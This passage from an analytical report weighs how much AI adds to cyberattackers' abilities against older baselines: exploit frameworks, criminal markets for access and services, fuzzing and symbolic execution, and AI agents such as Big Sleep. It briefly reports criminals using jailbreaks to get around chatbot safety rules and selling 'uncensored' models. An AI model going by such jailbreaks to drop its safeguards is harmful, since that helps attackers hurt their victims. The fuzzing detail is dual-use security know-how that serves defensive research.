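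Even these adjusted figures don't measure the effect of a module. The model accounts for large vendors but not for how many people use each product. Experts may also write modules for flaws that criminals are already exploiting. And security companies may recognise an attack more easily when they have a public exploit to study, so they could be missing more of the attacks on flaws without modules.

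Frameworks covered only a small share of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. In the same table, about 105 of the 921 had a module. For the others, almost nine in ten, attackers used public code, private code or a method that needed little code.

FIRST, the industry body behind EPSS, has since replaced this model. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that a newer version is 82 per cent better than earlier models at distinguishing exploited flaws. Public exploit code is still an input, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), but FIRST doesn't share the model or the underlying data, so outsiders can't test how much the scores would change without that input.

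All of these studies except Howard's track attacks on particular flaws, so they can't show whether tools increased the total number of attacks. If a new module leads attackers to switch from an older flaw to a new one, attacks on the new flaw rise sharply but the total stays the same.

### What the tools left to the user

Even AutoSploit left its users with a lot to do, starting with the choice of target. A search for Microsoft's web server software returned more than five million machines, and the list didn't show which owners could pay a ransom or which machine held the documents a spy wanted. AutoSploit also matched the user's search term against the names of Metasploit modules, which worked for a few common kinds of server but needed considerable preparation for anything else.

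Users also had to cope when an exploit failed. Each module is written for particular versions of a program, and a small difference in the target can make it fail. David Harley of the security company ESET told SecurityWeek that security companies also study Metasploit so that their products can block its modules. A user who understands the exploit can work out what went wrong and change it, but other users can only try another module or another victim, which is all that a Hail Mary mode does.

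A successful exploit gets the user into only one machine. The user still has to decide where to go next, gain access to more powerful accounts and avoid attention. Payloads can provide remote control, but the user still needs judgement to do these things. The two companies in Rowland found script kiddies easier to detect than educated hackers because they behaved in standard ways, didn't know when to give up and kept trying to get back in. They were also more likely to do damage if someone caught them on a system.

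The largest gap was the vulnerabilities that had no module. These made up 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the EPSS data, although many would have been of little use to an attacker. People who waited for others to publish exploits also lacked zero-days. They couldn't make what they lacked, though they could sometimes buy it from other criminals.

An AI system that only picks a suitable Metasploit module therefore takes over one of the easier jobs. To add more, it has to do some of the work described above. By 2026 there was evidence that AI agents could write missing exploits. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that script kiddies used to need a skilled programmer's code even for known vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can now write and run such code on demand. They tested it on prepared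 systems that nobody was defending, so the results provide less evidence about whether it can choose worthwhile victims or stay hidden in a company's network.

### Little harm, or harm that became normal?

People who think fears about AI are exaggerated can point to this history. Experts predicted that SATAN and AutoSploit would cause disaster, and neither did. Howard found that break-ins between 1989 and 1995 grew more slowly than the internet. Metasploit became a standard tool for security professionals, and it appeared in only a handful of Mandiant's ransomware cases from 2025. Ready-made attacks might do limited damage because everyone who uses a module relies on the same flaw, so one patch stops them all.

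But Howard's data stop eight years before Metasploit existed. The Mandiant figure can also understate Metasploit's role, because Metasploit's code is public and a criminal can copy an exploit into another program, which would keep the intrusion out of the count. And a patch doesn't necessarily stop the attacks, since the phf intrusions continued for more than two years after the fix came out.

The opposite reading is that the tools did a great deal of harm, which people came to regard as ordinary crime. Richard Pethia, who managed CERT, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that intruders were increasing their numbers and impact by sharing easy-to-use tools. CERT's count of reported incidents had risen from 132 in 1989 to over 2,400 in 1995. The Medusa ransomware group still depends on exploits that other people write. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites research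 in which attackers kept using an exploit for two or three years before replacing it on a large scale.

Pethia's figures don't separate the effect of the tools from the growth of the internet, and the later growth of cybercrime has other obvious causes, including ransom payments. Nobody can compare those decades with how they would have gone without Metasploit. There is good evidence that easy tools lead to more attacks on particular flaws, but only weak evidence of how much crime they added overall. The data don't support the claim that the tools did little harm, since a flat or slow-growing total could still be higher than it would have been without them.

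The second reading creates a problem for measuring AI's uplift. An estimate that uses recent crime figures as its baseline rightly excludes the harm from these tools. But the size of that baseline does not show whether another fall in the skill required would be harmless.

That depends on what held script kiddies back. If they were held back by the work the tools left undone, AI that does this work could let many of them cause serious damage. DFRLab doubts that organisations would cope well with a surge of even unsophisticated attacks. If most were held back by conscience or fear of arrest, better tools would change less. Schneier is pessimistic in this case too, arguing that doctors and engineers also learn ethics during their long training, and that people who get the ability from a machine can skip that training. His argument is an analogy, and the attackers in Ramirez-Silva and Dacier's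 records seem to have been organised and quick, which suggests that skilled people can also be the keenest users of tools meant to make skill unnecessary.

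## Buying an attack instead of learning to make one

Someone who can't do the work that Metasploit leaves to its users may be able to pay another criminal to do it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how this trade developed. Early sellers offered tools that were hard to use, so customers also paid for help setting them up. Sellers later found it more profitable to bundle the tool and the help and charge for access, a model called cybercrime as a service. The trade includes access brokers and groups that rent out botnets, which are collections of hijacked machines.

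### What the buyer still has to do

| Product | What the seller provides | What is left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit | Code on a web page that attacks visitors' browsers | Bringing victims to the page and choosing the malware to install |
| Malware kit | A malicious program and the means to control it | Getting it onto victims' machines and using what it collects |
| Phishing kit | A fake login page that records passwords | Putting the page online, sending convincing messages and using the passwords |
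| Denial of service for hire | A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline | Naming the target |
| Stolen access | A way into an account or a company's network | The rest of the attack |
| Ransomware for affiliates | The encryption program, in return for a share of the ransom | Getting in, stealing the data and spreading the program |
| Hacker for hire | The password or contents of a particular account | Naming the victim and sometimes supplying personal details |

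Buyers can combine these products. Under a pay-per-install deal, for example, someone with a malware kit pays a seller to install the malware on other people's machines. But buying one part of an attack doesn't ensure the rest will work. Even the gang that Murray and colleagues modelled, which rents its ransomware, fails in most attempts. Criminals who want money also have to cash out, turning stolen card numbers or ransoms into funds they can safely spend.

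### How much is really for sale

A criminal with no technical skill could assemble a whole attack if sellers offered every part. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) examined whether they did on eight anonymous online markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. These markets mainly sold drugs but also carried about 44,000 listings for digital and miscellaneous goods. The researchers labelled 1,500 of those listings by hand, trained a classifier to sort the rest, and used customer reviews to estimate the minimum number of sales.

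They expected standard products to appear on such markets because strangers can trade them without much trust, since one denial-of-service seller is about as good as another. Someone who needs custom malware has more reason to deal privately with people they know, or to write it themselves.

Sales to other criminals came to at least $8 million over the whole period, and cash-out products such as stolen card details made up about 93 per cent of that. Malware brought in about $58,000 and exploits less than $18,000. The median price of an exploit was around $5, and many were simple malicious macros for Microsoft Office. The researchers found nobody offering staff to deal with victims, or web injects, which alter a bank's website in the victim's browser. Sellers in the telephone category offered phone lines but not people to make the fraudulent calls. Some of the botnet listings were only tutorials,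 which leave the buyer to do the work.

van Wegberg and colleagues point out that these markets seemed to offer all the main parts of a ransomware business. The FBI put ransomware's profits at over $1 billion in 2016, so newcomers should have rushed to buy the parts, yet trade in them grew slowly. The researchers conclude that some critical parts of the work were still hard to buy.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because newcomers could have bought the parts elsewhere. Anonymous markets suit one-off purchases in English but not subscriptions or affiliate schemes. Sellers of rare exploits, such as iPhone exploits, also prefer private deals. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a stranger could buy in 2017 than of what a well-connected gang could buy, then or now.

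### The price of getting in

Stolen access is easy to buy and often cheap. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports median prices of $5 on one market and $7 on another for access to individual victims' online accounts.

Access to a company costs more. An older year-long survey by the security firm KELA put the typical price at $1,000, but expensive offers for large firms raised the mean to $5,400, according to Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company*. Rapid7, another security firm, found an average asking price of just over $2,700 on three forums in the second half of 2024, with 39 per cent of offers between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*.

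A year later the average had apparently risen about fortyfold. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) puts it at $113,275 for the second half of 2025. But Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had far higher prices than the rest. The average on the other new forum, the invitation-only RAMP, was almost $6,400. Among the forums in both samples, prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical buyer would pay.

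These are also asking prices, and court cases suggest that some buyers pay much less. *Jordanian initial access broker pleads guilty to helping target 50 companies* (The Record) describes a broker who sold an undercover FBI agent access to 50 companies in 2023 for $5,000, or $100 each. The FBI then paid him $15,000 for a program that disables security software. *Romanian hacker pleads guilty to selling access to Oregon state networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports a price of $3,000 for administrator access to a state emergency management network.

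At this stage, these prices limit how much AI can save an attacker who will accept any company as a victim. If a gang can buy access to a suitable network for $3,000, an AI model that breaks into a similar network saves it at most $3,000 per victim. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular company, because brokers sell access only to the networks they happen to have broken into.

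### Why paying may not work

In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) tested hacking services by hiring them. Working with Google, they invented victims, each with a Gmail account, a website and a colleague or spouse. They then posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into the accounts.

Ten services never replied, and nine refused the job, some saying they no longer hacked Gmail even though they still advertised it. Three were frauds, including one whose website showed a progress bar and then demanded payment to decrypt a password it had not stolen. Only five services attacked the accounts, and three of those logged in.

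The successful services sent phishing emails that led to a copy of Google's login page, where they collected both the password and the code that Google had texted to the victim. They succeeded partly because the researchers, who were playing the victims, sometimes clicked the links and typed in the codes. When the same three services attacked real people, Google's records show that they produced a valid text-message code for only 34 per cent of accounts.

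Services that failed generally didn't ask for payment, so buyers often lost more time than money to unreliable sellers, but two of the frauds took payment in advance and did nothing. Prices also changed during the job. One service advertised $123 and charged $383. Mirian and colleagues give two-factor authentication as a main reason for such increases.

The three working services had few customers. Google traced attacks on 372 accounts to them over seven months in 2018, while phishing kits affected more than 12 million users a year. Advertisements are a misleading baseline, since counting all 27 sellers of Gmail hacking would have overestimated the working supply ninefold. The failure rate may have changed since the study.

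Better sellers may exist, but a newcomer may need contacts as well as money to reach them. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) reports a median exploit price of $100 on open forums and $2,000 on a Russian market whose administrators approve each member. Sellers on the open forums often repackaged existing exploits. Some hack-for-hire companies also sell only to a limited audience or work through private investigators, according to TechRepublic's *The business of hackers-for-hire threat actors*.

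Either party to a purchase could also be working for the police. An undercover officer bought from the Jordanian broker, whom the FBI identified partly because he had registered his forum account with an email address from an old US visa application. An officer can pose as a seller just as easily.

### Where AI could add most

When the baseline is a hired service, AI adds only what the person couldn't have bought. A paid service may already succeed most of the time at knocking a small website offline, which leaves AI little to add. If no seller will take the job, the baseline falls to whatever the person could do without help. AI could therefore make the largest difference for people with an unusual target, little money or no criminal contacts, provided it can do the work.

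But AI models have some of the same drawbacks as criminal sellers. Hughes and colleagues found forum members complaining that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules, often stopped working within a week. Others hit usage limits or looked for ways to avoid bans. A company that runs a chatbot can also see what its users ask for, which gives the police another possible source of evidence. People can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers, but forum members found these models slower and less useful.

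### What criminals have done with AI

Hughes and colleagues used an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that contained AI-related keywords, and closely read about 3,200 of them. They later added data up to July 2026.

Members who could already program found AI useful for routine code, often in legitimate jobs. Beginners gained little, and most people still relied on ready-made scripts for tasks specific to cybercrime. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. AI had caught on mainly in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as websites filled with junk text to earn advertising money, social media bots and romance scams. From January 2026, members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for ordinary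 programming in criminal businesses, but newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the tests by Sperisen and colleagues, in which Claude Code wrote working exploits for beginners. A model may be able to write an exploit that few criminals need because an old script already works. Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory tests are a poor guide to adoption because a new method can cost more than a mature one that already fits the criminals' business.

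A second forum study also found little discussion of AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments matched (0.3 per cent), although the monthly number of matches rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. The hacking community accounted for 62 per cent of the matches. The bank fraud community had three matches in eight years, and the money laundering community had five.

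Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as rapid adoption by communities that share technical knowledge and very little by those that commit fraud. But they counted mentions of AI, and someone who writes scam messages with ChatGPT has no particular reason to mention it. They also cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Even in the hacking community, AI terms appeared in only about 1 per cent of posts and comments, so their claim that AI "saturates" such communities is hard to accept.

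### Sold as a service, or a replacement for one?

Criminals have sold AI much as they sell other tools. The best-known products are "dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, whose sellers promise a model without safety rules. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that a search of three forums for the names of uncensored models returned 16,106 listings, only 32 of which were about such models. Twenty of those advertised finished applications, and the rest included instructions for building one without paying.

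The people behind one such chatbot eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues saw many requests for free access to these products but no significant evidence that the products had helped beginners. Forum members also resell accounts on mainstream chatbots. Since January 2026, the researchers have seen more sellers take money for Claude access that they don't have, the same kind of fraud that people can face when they pay for hacking.

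AI also seems to be replacing paid work. When forum members asked for bots that could browse shopping sites like a human, others generally told them to use an AI company's own agent. In 2026 many members reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs, although much of that work was legal.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they studied open forums, which exclude closed groups and people who keep their methods private. They argue that if AI had greatly improved hacking, someone would have started selling tools or guides based on it, and they found no serious trade in these. This argument works well for techniques that are hard to copy, but it is weaker if customers can get the same help directly from a chatbot, because sellers would then have little to offer.

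## How fuzzing and symbolic execution find flaws

Attackers who have no one to sell them a zero-day can search for one with free tools such as fuzzers. These tools had found thousands of vulnerabilities before language models could help. An AI model that finds a new flaw gives uplift only if the existing tools would have missed it, taken longer to find it or needed an expert to set them up.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

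The simplest fuzzers change valid files at random. Most of the altered files fail the program's first few checks and never reach the code after them. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches, and keeps changing the inputs that reached new parts.

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the best-known example, combines brute force with this kind of feedback. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, from the project that took over its development, describes a loop that works roughly like this:

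1. The user supplies seed inputs, such as a few small, valid images for a program that opens images. AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue and trims it, deleting blocks of data that make no difference to the path the program takes.
3. It makes many altered copies. At first it works systematically, flipping bits, adding small numbers and inserting special values such as zero or the largest possible integer. Later it combines random changes and splices inputs together.
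4. It runs the program on each copy. The compiler has added instructions at every branch, known as instrumentation, which record each jump from one block of code to another.
5. If a copy causes a jump that no earlier input caused, AFL adds it to the queue. It also keeps a copy that clearly changes how often a jump happens, such as twice instead of once. It discards the other copies.
6. It saves copies that crash the program, then returns to step 2.

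Each new round of changes starts from a file in the queue that already passes some of the checks. One test used GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, and started from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 different jumps, while AFL, using coverage guidance and a comparable number of runs, reached 2,597. AFL also built a patch file containing four separate edits without any description of the format.

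A program can also misuse memory without crashing. If it reads one byte past the end of a buffer, it often gets a meaningless value and carries on. A fuzzer therefore needs an oracle, a check for whether a run went wrong. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes one that is now widely used with fuzzers. The tool keeps a map with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory, recording which of them the program may use. It puts a forbidden zone around each buffer and delays the reuse of memory the program has freed. Instructions added to the program check the map before each read or write and stop the program if the access isn't allowed.

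AddressSanitizer found over 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. It slowed programs by 73 per cent on average, so a fuzzer using it tests fewer inputs an hour. It also misses some errors, such as a write so far past the end of one buffer that it lands inside another, because its map of memory marks that location as allowed.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution works out which inputs would make a program fail, instead of trying inputs one after another. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues explain it in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) with a short function that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*. The function starts with x = 1 and y = 0. If *a* isn't zero, it sets y to 4 and then, if *b* is zero, sets x to 2(a + b). The function fails if x and y end up equal.

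The symbolic execution engine leaves *a* and *b* as unknowns. When it reaches a branch, it follows both sides and notes what must be true of the inputs on each. The list of conditions for one route through the program is its path condition. This function has three paths:

| Path condition | x | y | Can x equal y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b = 0 | 2(a + b) | 4 | Yes |

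The engine passes the last path condition and the equation 2(a + b) = 4 to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver returns a = 2 and b = 0. Someone testing random pairs of 4-byte numbers would almost never pick that pair.

Symbolic execution is difficult because the number of paths through a program can double at every branch. A program with 30 independent branches has 2^30 paths, over a billion, and a loop can add more branches each time it repeats. Some kinds of arithmetic, such as multiplying unknowns, are also hard for the solver. According to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), constraint solving is still the main bottleneck on large programs.

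Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") reduces the work by following one real run at a time. Suppose the engine runs the function with a = 1 and b = 1. It records the conditions a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0, reverses the second, and uses the solver to find an input that fits. The solver might return a = 1 and b = 0, which reaches the failure. The engine doesn't need the solver to check whether each branch is possible, because the real run has already taken it. But the engine's model of the program can be wrong, especially where the program calls outside code. Baldoni and colleagues cite a study in which over 60 per cent of new inputs took a different path from the one predicted.

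*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) reports that Microsoft ran this method for more than 400 machine-years between 2007 and 2012, across hundreds of Windows applications. The method found a third of all the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7. Baldoni and colleagues add that Microsoft's other testing methods had missed those bugs.

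### A four-byte check

*Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the method matters with the example of a program that reads four bytes and crashes only if they spell MAZE. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a blind guess has a 1 in 256^4 chance of success, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every combination would take about 50 days.

Coverage feedback doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes at once. MXXX is closer to the answer than XXXX, but both fail the same check and cause the same jump, so AFL discards MXXX. If the program checks one byte at a time, MXXX passes the first check and reaches new code, so AFL keeps it and starts on the second byte. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so all four take at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about a second.

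A fuzzer can get this feedback even from a program that compares the whole word. AFL++ can split large comparisons into smaller ones when it compiles a program, if the user turns this option on. Steelix, the fuzzer that Li and colleagues built, measures how many bytes match and doesn't need the source code.

The figure of 1,024 applies only if the fuzzer changes just the four bytes that matter. If those bytes could be anywhere in a 1,000-byte file, the fuzzer may have to try 256 values in each of 1,000 positions for each letter. That is about a million tries, or 17 minutes at the same speed. Byte-by-byte feedback fails if the program first runs the input through a hash function, which scrambles it into a number. Every byte of that number depends on the whole input, so getting one byte right doesn't make the next any easier.

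A solver takes the condition "input = MAZE" and returns MAZE without guessing, and a single run confirms the crash. But the symbolic execution engine first has to reach the comparison, and in a large program it may run out of time exploring other paths.

### Combining the two

A hybrid uses a fuzzer for most of the search and a solver for the checks the fuzzer can't get past. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) builds one on top of the fuzzer AFL. When AFL stops finding new paths, Driller traces the inputs in AFL's queue and looks for branches that none of them took. It uses the solver to find inputs that would take those branches, then gives them to AFL to alter further.

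Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each method had up to 24 hours per program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77. AFL got stuck on 41 programs. The solver found useful new inputs for 13 of those, which led to nine more crashes.

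One of the nine was in a program for testing electrical designs. The input had to begin with either 13,980 or 809,110 as a 4-byte number, and AFL got stuck there almost immediately. The solver supplied both numbers and later got AFL past two more sets of checks. Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

Simple fuzzing with AFL found 68 of Driller's 77 crashes in this test without a solver. The test programs differed from ordinary software because DARPA had them written for the contest. Michal Zalewski, AFL's original author, called the approach viable in *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (Eißfeldt, 2016), a mailing-list discussion, but added that new bugs in real, well-fuzzed code would be stronger evidence.

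The contest shows how much machines could do without language models. In the qualifying round, teams' systems had 24 hours to find memory flaws in 131 programs without human help, and had to prove each flaw with an input that crashed the program. The best team crashed as many of the 126 programs as Driller did, although Stephens and colleagues had more time to prepare. The contest as a whole also required systems to exploit and patch flaws, and by its final in August 2016, machines were finding, exploiting and patching them.

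An AI system is therefore not new just because it finds, exploits and patches flaws without a human. Whether it can do this in ordinary software is the harder question. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Cyber Grand Challenge used a special operating system called DECREE, whereas DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source projects.

### What fuzzers found in real software

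Fuzzers had already found large numbers of bugs in ordinary software by then. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes two years of fuzzing FFmpeg, free software for recording, converting and playing audio and video, which Chrome and the media player VLC use. The two Google engineers began with about 500 processor cores and altered sample files from public collections using what they call trivial methods. They later used 2,000 cores, better methods and more varied samples.

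FFmpeg's developers made the first fix in January 2012 and had made 1,120 by January 2014. Only some of the bugs they fixed were security problems. Many rounds of fuzzing produced fewer crashes than the round before, but Jurczyk and Coldwind still advised people not to open untrusted media files with FFmpeg unless they isolated it from the rest of the system.

Google launched its free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, in 2016. By May 2017 it was running 10 trillion test inputs a day, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). The later figures in this table come from Google (2023) and the project's page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

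| | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 found | 264 possible |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 fixed | over 8,800 fixed |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 fixed | over 13,000 fixed |

Google announced AI-powered fuzzing in August 2023, so some of the latest total may be due to language models. The February 2023 figures are a safer measure of what fuzzers achieved without them.

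Attackers can't expect the same results from the same tools. They can download AFL++ for free, but few criminals have 2,000 cores to spare for a single program, and developers have already fixed the flaws that OSS-Fuzz found. A fuzzer may therefore help an attacker a great deal with a neglected program but very little with a heavily tested one, so the tool baseline for finding flaws depends on the target.

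### What "fuzzed for years" leaves out

A fuzzer can run on a project for years without reaching most of its code. GStreamer, the software that opens media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which reached about 19 per cent of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and those for the compression program bzip2 reached 93 per cent of its code.

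Someone has to write a harness for each part of a program and keep it working. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to compile, so the service doesn't fuzz them, though their developers may believe it does. Harness writers also tend to focus on code that reads files, because attackers can reach it most easily, and neglect code that writes them. Researchers were still finding vulnerabilities in Exiv2, a library for image metadata, more than three years after it joined OSS-Fuzz, and GitHub attributes the missed flaws to this habit.

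Fuzzing can also miss flaws in dependencies, the outside libraries that a program relies on. Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu Linux, had 16 harnesses that reached about 60 per cent of its code. But Evince, the document viewer that used Poppler, also came with DjVuLibre, a library that OSS-Fuzz didn't test. GitHub's researchers found a flaw in DjVuLibre that let an attacker take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file.

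These gaps affect any claim that AI found something fuzzers couldn't. If no harness reached the flawed code, the fuzzers could not have found the flaw. The AI may have saved the attacker the work of writing a harness, which is uplift for someone who can't write one. But the result doesn't show that AI is better than a fuzzer at finding flaws in code that both can reach.

These cases can be hard to tell apart, as a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, shows. After an AI agent found the flaw, Google Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, investigated why fuzzers hadn't. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the extension containing the flaw, and another harness used an older version of the code that didn't have the flaw. The researchers then ran AFL on a version with the flaw, but AFL hadn't found it after 150 CPU-hours. That is a modest amount of fuzzing, since the 500 cores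 at the start of the FFmpeg campaign could have done it in 18 minutes. The flaw therefore wasn't easy to find with AFL, but a longer run or a better fuzzer might have found it.

Part of the difficulty was that SQLite reads commands written in a language called SQL, and most random changes to a command break its grammar, so SQLite rejects it before running it. AFL users can supply a dictionary of keywords, which AFL combines until some of the results are valid commands. Google Project Zero added the keywords needed for this flaw, but AFL could find it quickly only if it started from an example very close to the one that caused the crash, because reaching new code was a poor sign that an input was closer to triggering the flaw.

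A fuzzer can miss a flaw even when it reaches every line. In an example from GitHub, a web server divides by a number that becomes zero only when a field in the request equals 4,312. The fuzzer ran that line 1,910 times without trying that value. Moving from 4,000 to 4,311 wouldn't have increased coverage, because both values take the same path as 4,312 until the crash. Splitting comparisons, which solves the MAZE problem, doesn't help here because the program never compares the field with anything. Fuzzers can track the values used in divisions, but someone has to decide which values are worth tracking.

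Fuzzers miss other flaws because they limit run time and file size. AFL normally accepts inputs of up to 1 megabyte and gives each run a small fraction of a second, so that it can try as many inputs as possible. One flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, and one in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger. The Poppler flaw would be little use to an attacker because it takes so long to trigger, but a flaw that takes a few seconds could be useful, and a fuzzer could still miss it.

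Some flaws never cause a crash. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, AddressSanitizer detects no error. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) cites the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, who found that its vulnerabilities usually begin as logic errors and corrupt memory only when someone exploits them. Fuzzers can find logic errors, but someone has to know what the right answer looks like and write an oracle that checks for it, for instance by comparing the answers of two programs that should agree. Google (2017) reports that OSS-Fuzz found an arithmetic error in OpenSSL.

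Fuzzing also gives diminishing returns. AFL found many bugs in SQLite in 2015, but Google Project Zero suggests that after years of use it has reached "a natural saturation point" there. Saturation applies to a particular combination of harness, seed inputs, fuzzer and oracle, and changing any of them can expose more flaws. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding security problems within hours of adding each of these image programs. People had already fuzzed and audited both extensively, and one experienced fuzzer user thought the easy bugs were gone. OSS-Fuzz eventually found more than 425 security problems in the two programs. Either earlier fuzzing and audits had missed them or newer code had introduced them.

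## AI compared with fuzzers and static analysers on the same code

Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found the SQLite flaw that AFL had missed. The team reported the flaw in October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

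Big Sleep ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and used variant analysis, starting from one bug and looking for similar ones. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to find related problems that the changes had not fixed. Attackers use this method too, because developers often fix one flaw and leave a similar one elsewhere.

SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. One function didn't allow for the −1. It subtracted 1 and used the result, −2, as a position in a list, so it wrote to memory before the start of the list. The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent then searched the code for a built-in alternative, found generate_series, and wrote a one-line query that crashed the program.

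Neither SQLite's OSS-Fuzz harness nor the alternative harness could have reached the flaw. SQLite's AFL project included a set-up for the program Big Sleep tested, but few people seem to have used it. The flaw was also too recent to be in any official release. Years of fuzzing SQLite therefore don't show whether a fuzzer could have found it, and the only evidence on that question is the 150 CPU-hours of AFL that the Big Sleep team ran afterwards.

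Even the comparison between the agent and AFL is uneven, because the agent started from a related code change, a hint that AFL can't use. Google Project Zero reports AFL's computing time but not the agent's, and it doesn't report how many changes the agent examined without finding anything. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as good as the agent at finding vulnerabilities, though that judgement was about the models of 2024.

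### Tests on known flaws

A comparison can be fairer if every tool runs on code whose flaws are already known. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) used five programs containing 25 known flaws, which DARPA had modified for its AI Cyber Challenge. They trained a small language model, also called VulnLLM-R, to detect vulnerabilities. They gave it and two larger commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, the same scaffold and compared the resulting agents with existing tools.

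Two fuzzers, AFL++ for C programs and Jazzer for Java programs, each ran for 24 hours on one processor core per harness and found relatively few of the flaws. CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code with prewritten queries, found two. The three agents found the most, and VulnLLM-R finished each program within an hour on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

The scoring favoured the models, though. A fuzzer got credit only for an input that triggered the flaw, while a model got credit for labelling as vulnerable any function that the official patch changed. A model can therefore score well by labelling many functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled as vulnerable 1,834 of the 3,347 functions it checked in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two known flaws. A tool that picked 55 per cent of functions at random would, on average, get credit for 55 per cent of the flaws whose patch changes one function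 and 91 per cent (1 − 0.45³) of those whose patch changes three. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the three agents.

The budgets are also hard to compare. An hour on an H100 costs much more than an hour on an ordinary CPU core. The fuzzing budget of 24 core-hours per harness is also very small, less than a sixth of what AFL got on SQLite. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that a model can quickly narrow down where to look for flaws, but not that it can prove more of them than a well-run fuzzer.

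Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran a larger test with newer models but no fuzzers. They collected 265 known flaws in real software, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. They tested four static analysers, five specialised tools built on language models, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. To measure false alarms, they also ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects.

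| Tool | Known flaws found | False alarms in C/C++ projects | False alarms in Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 192 of 265 (72%) | 74% | 82% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 165 of 265 (62%) | 9% | 32% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 86% | 77% |
| SpotBugs (Java only) | 23 of 155 (15%) | – | 86% |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 (3%) | 100% | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer (C/C++ only) | 0 of 110 | 86% | – |

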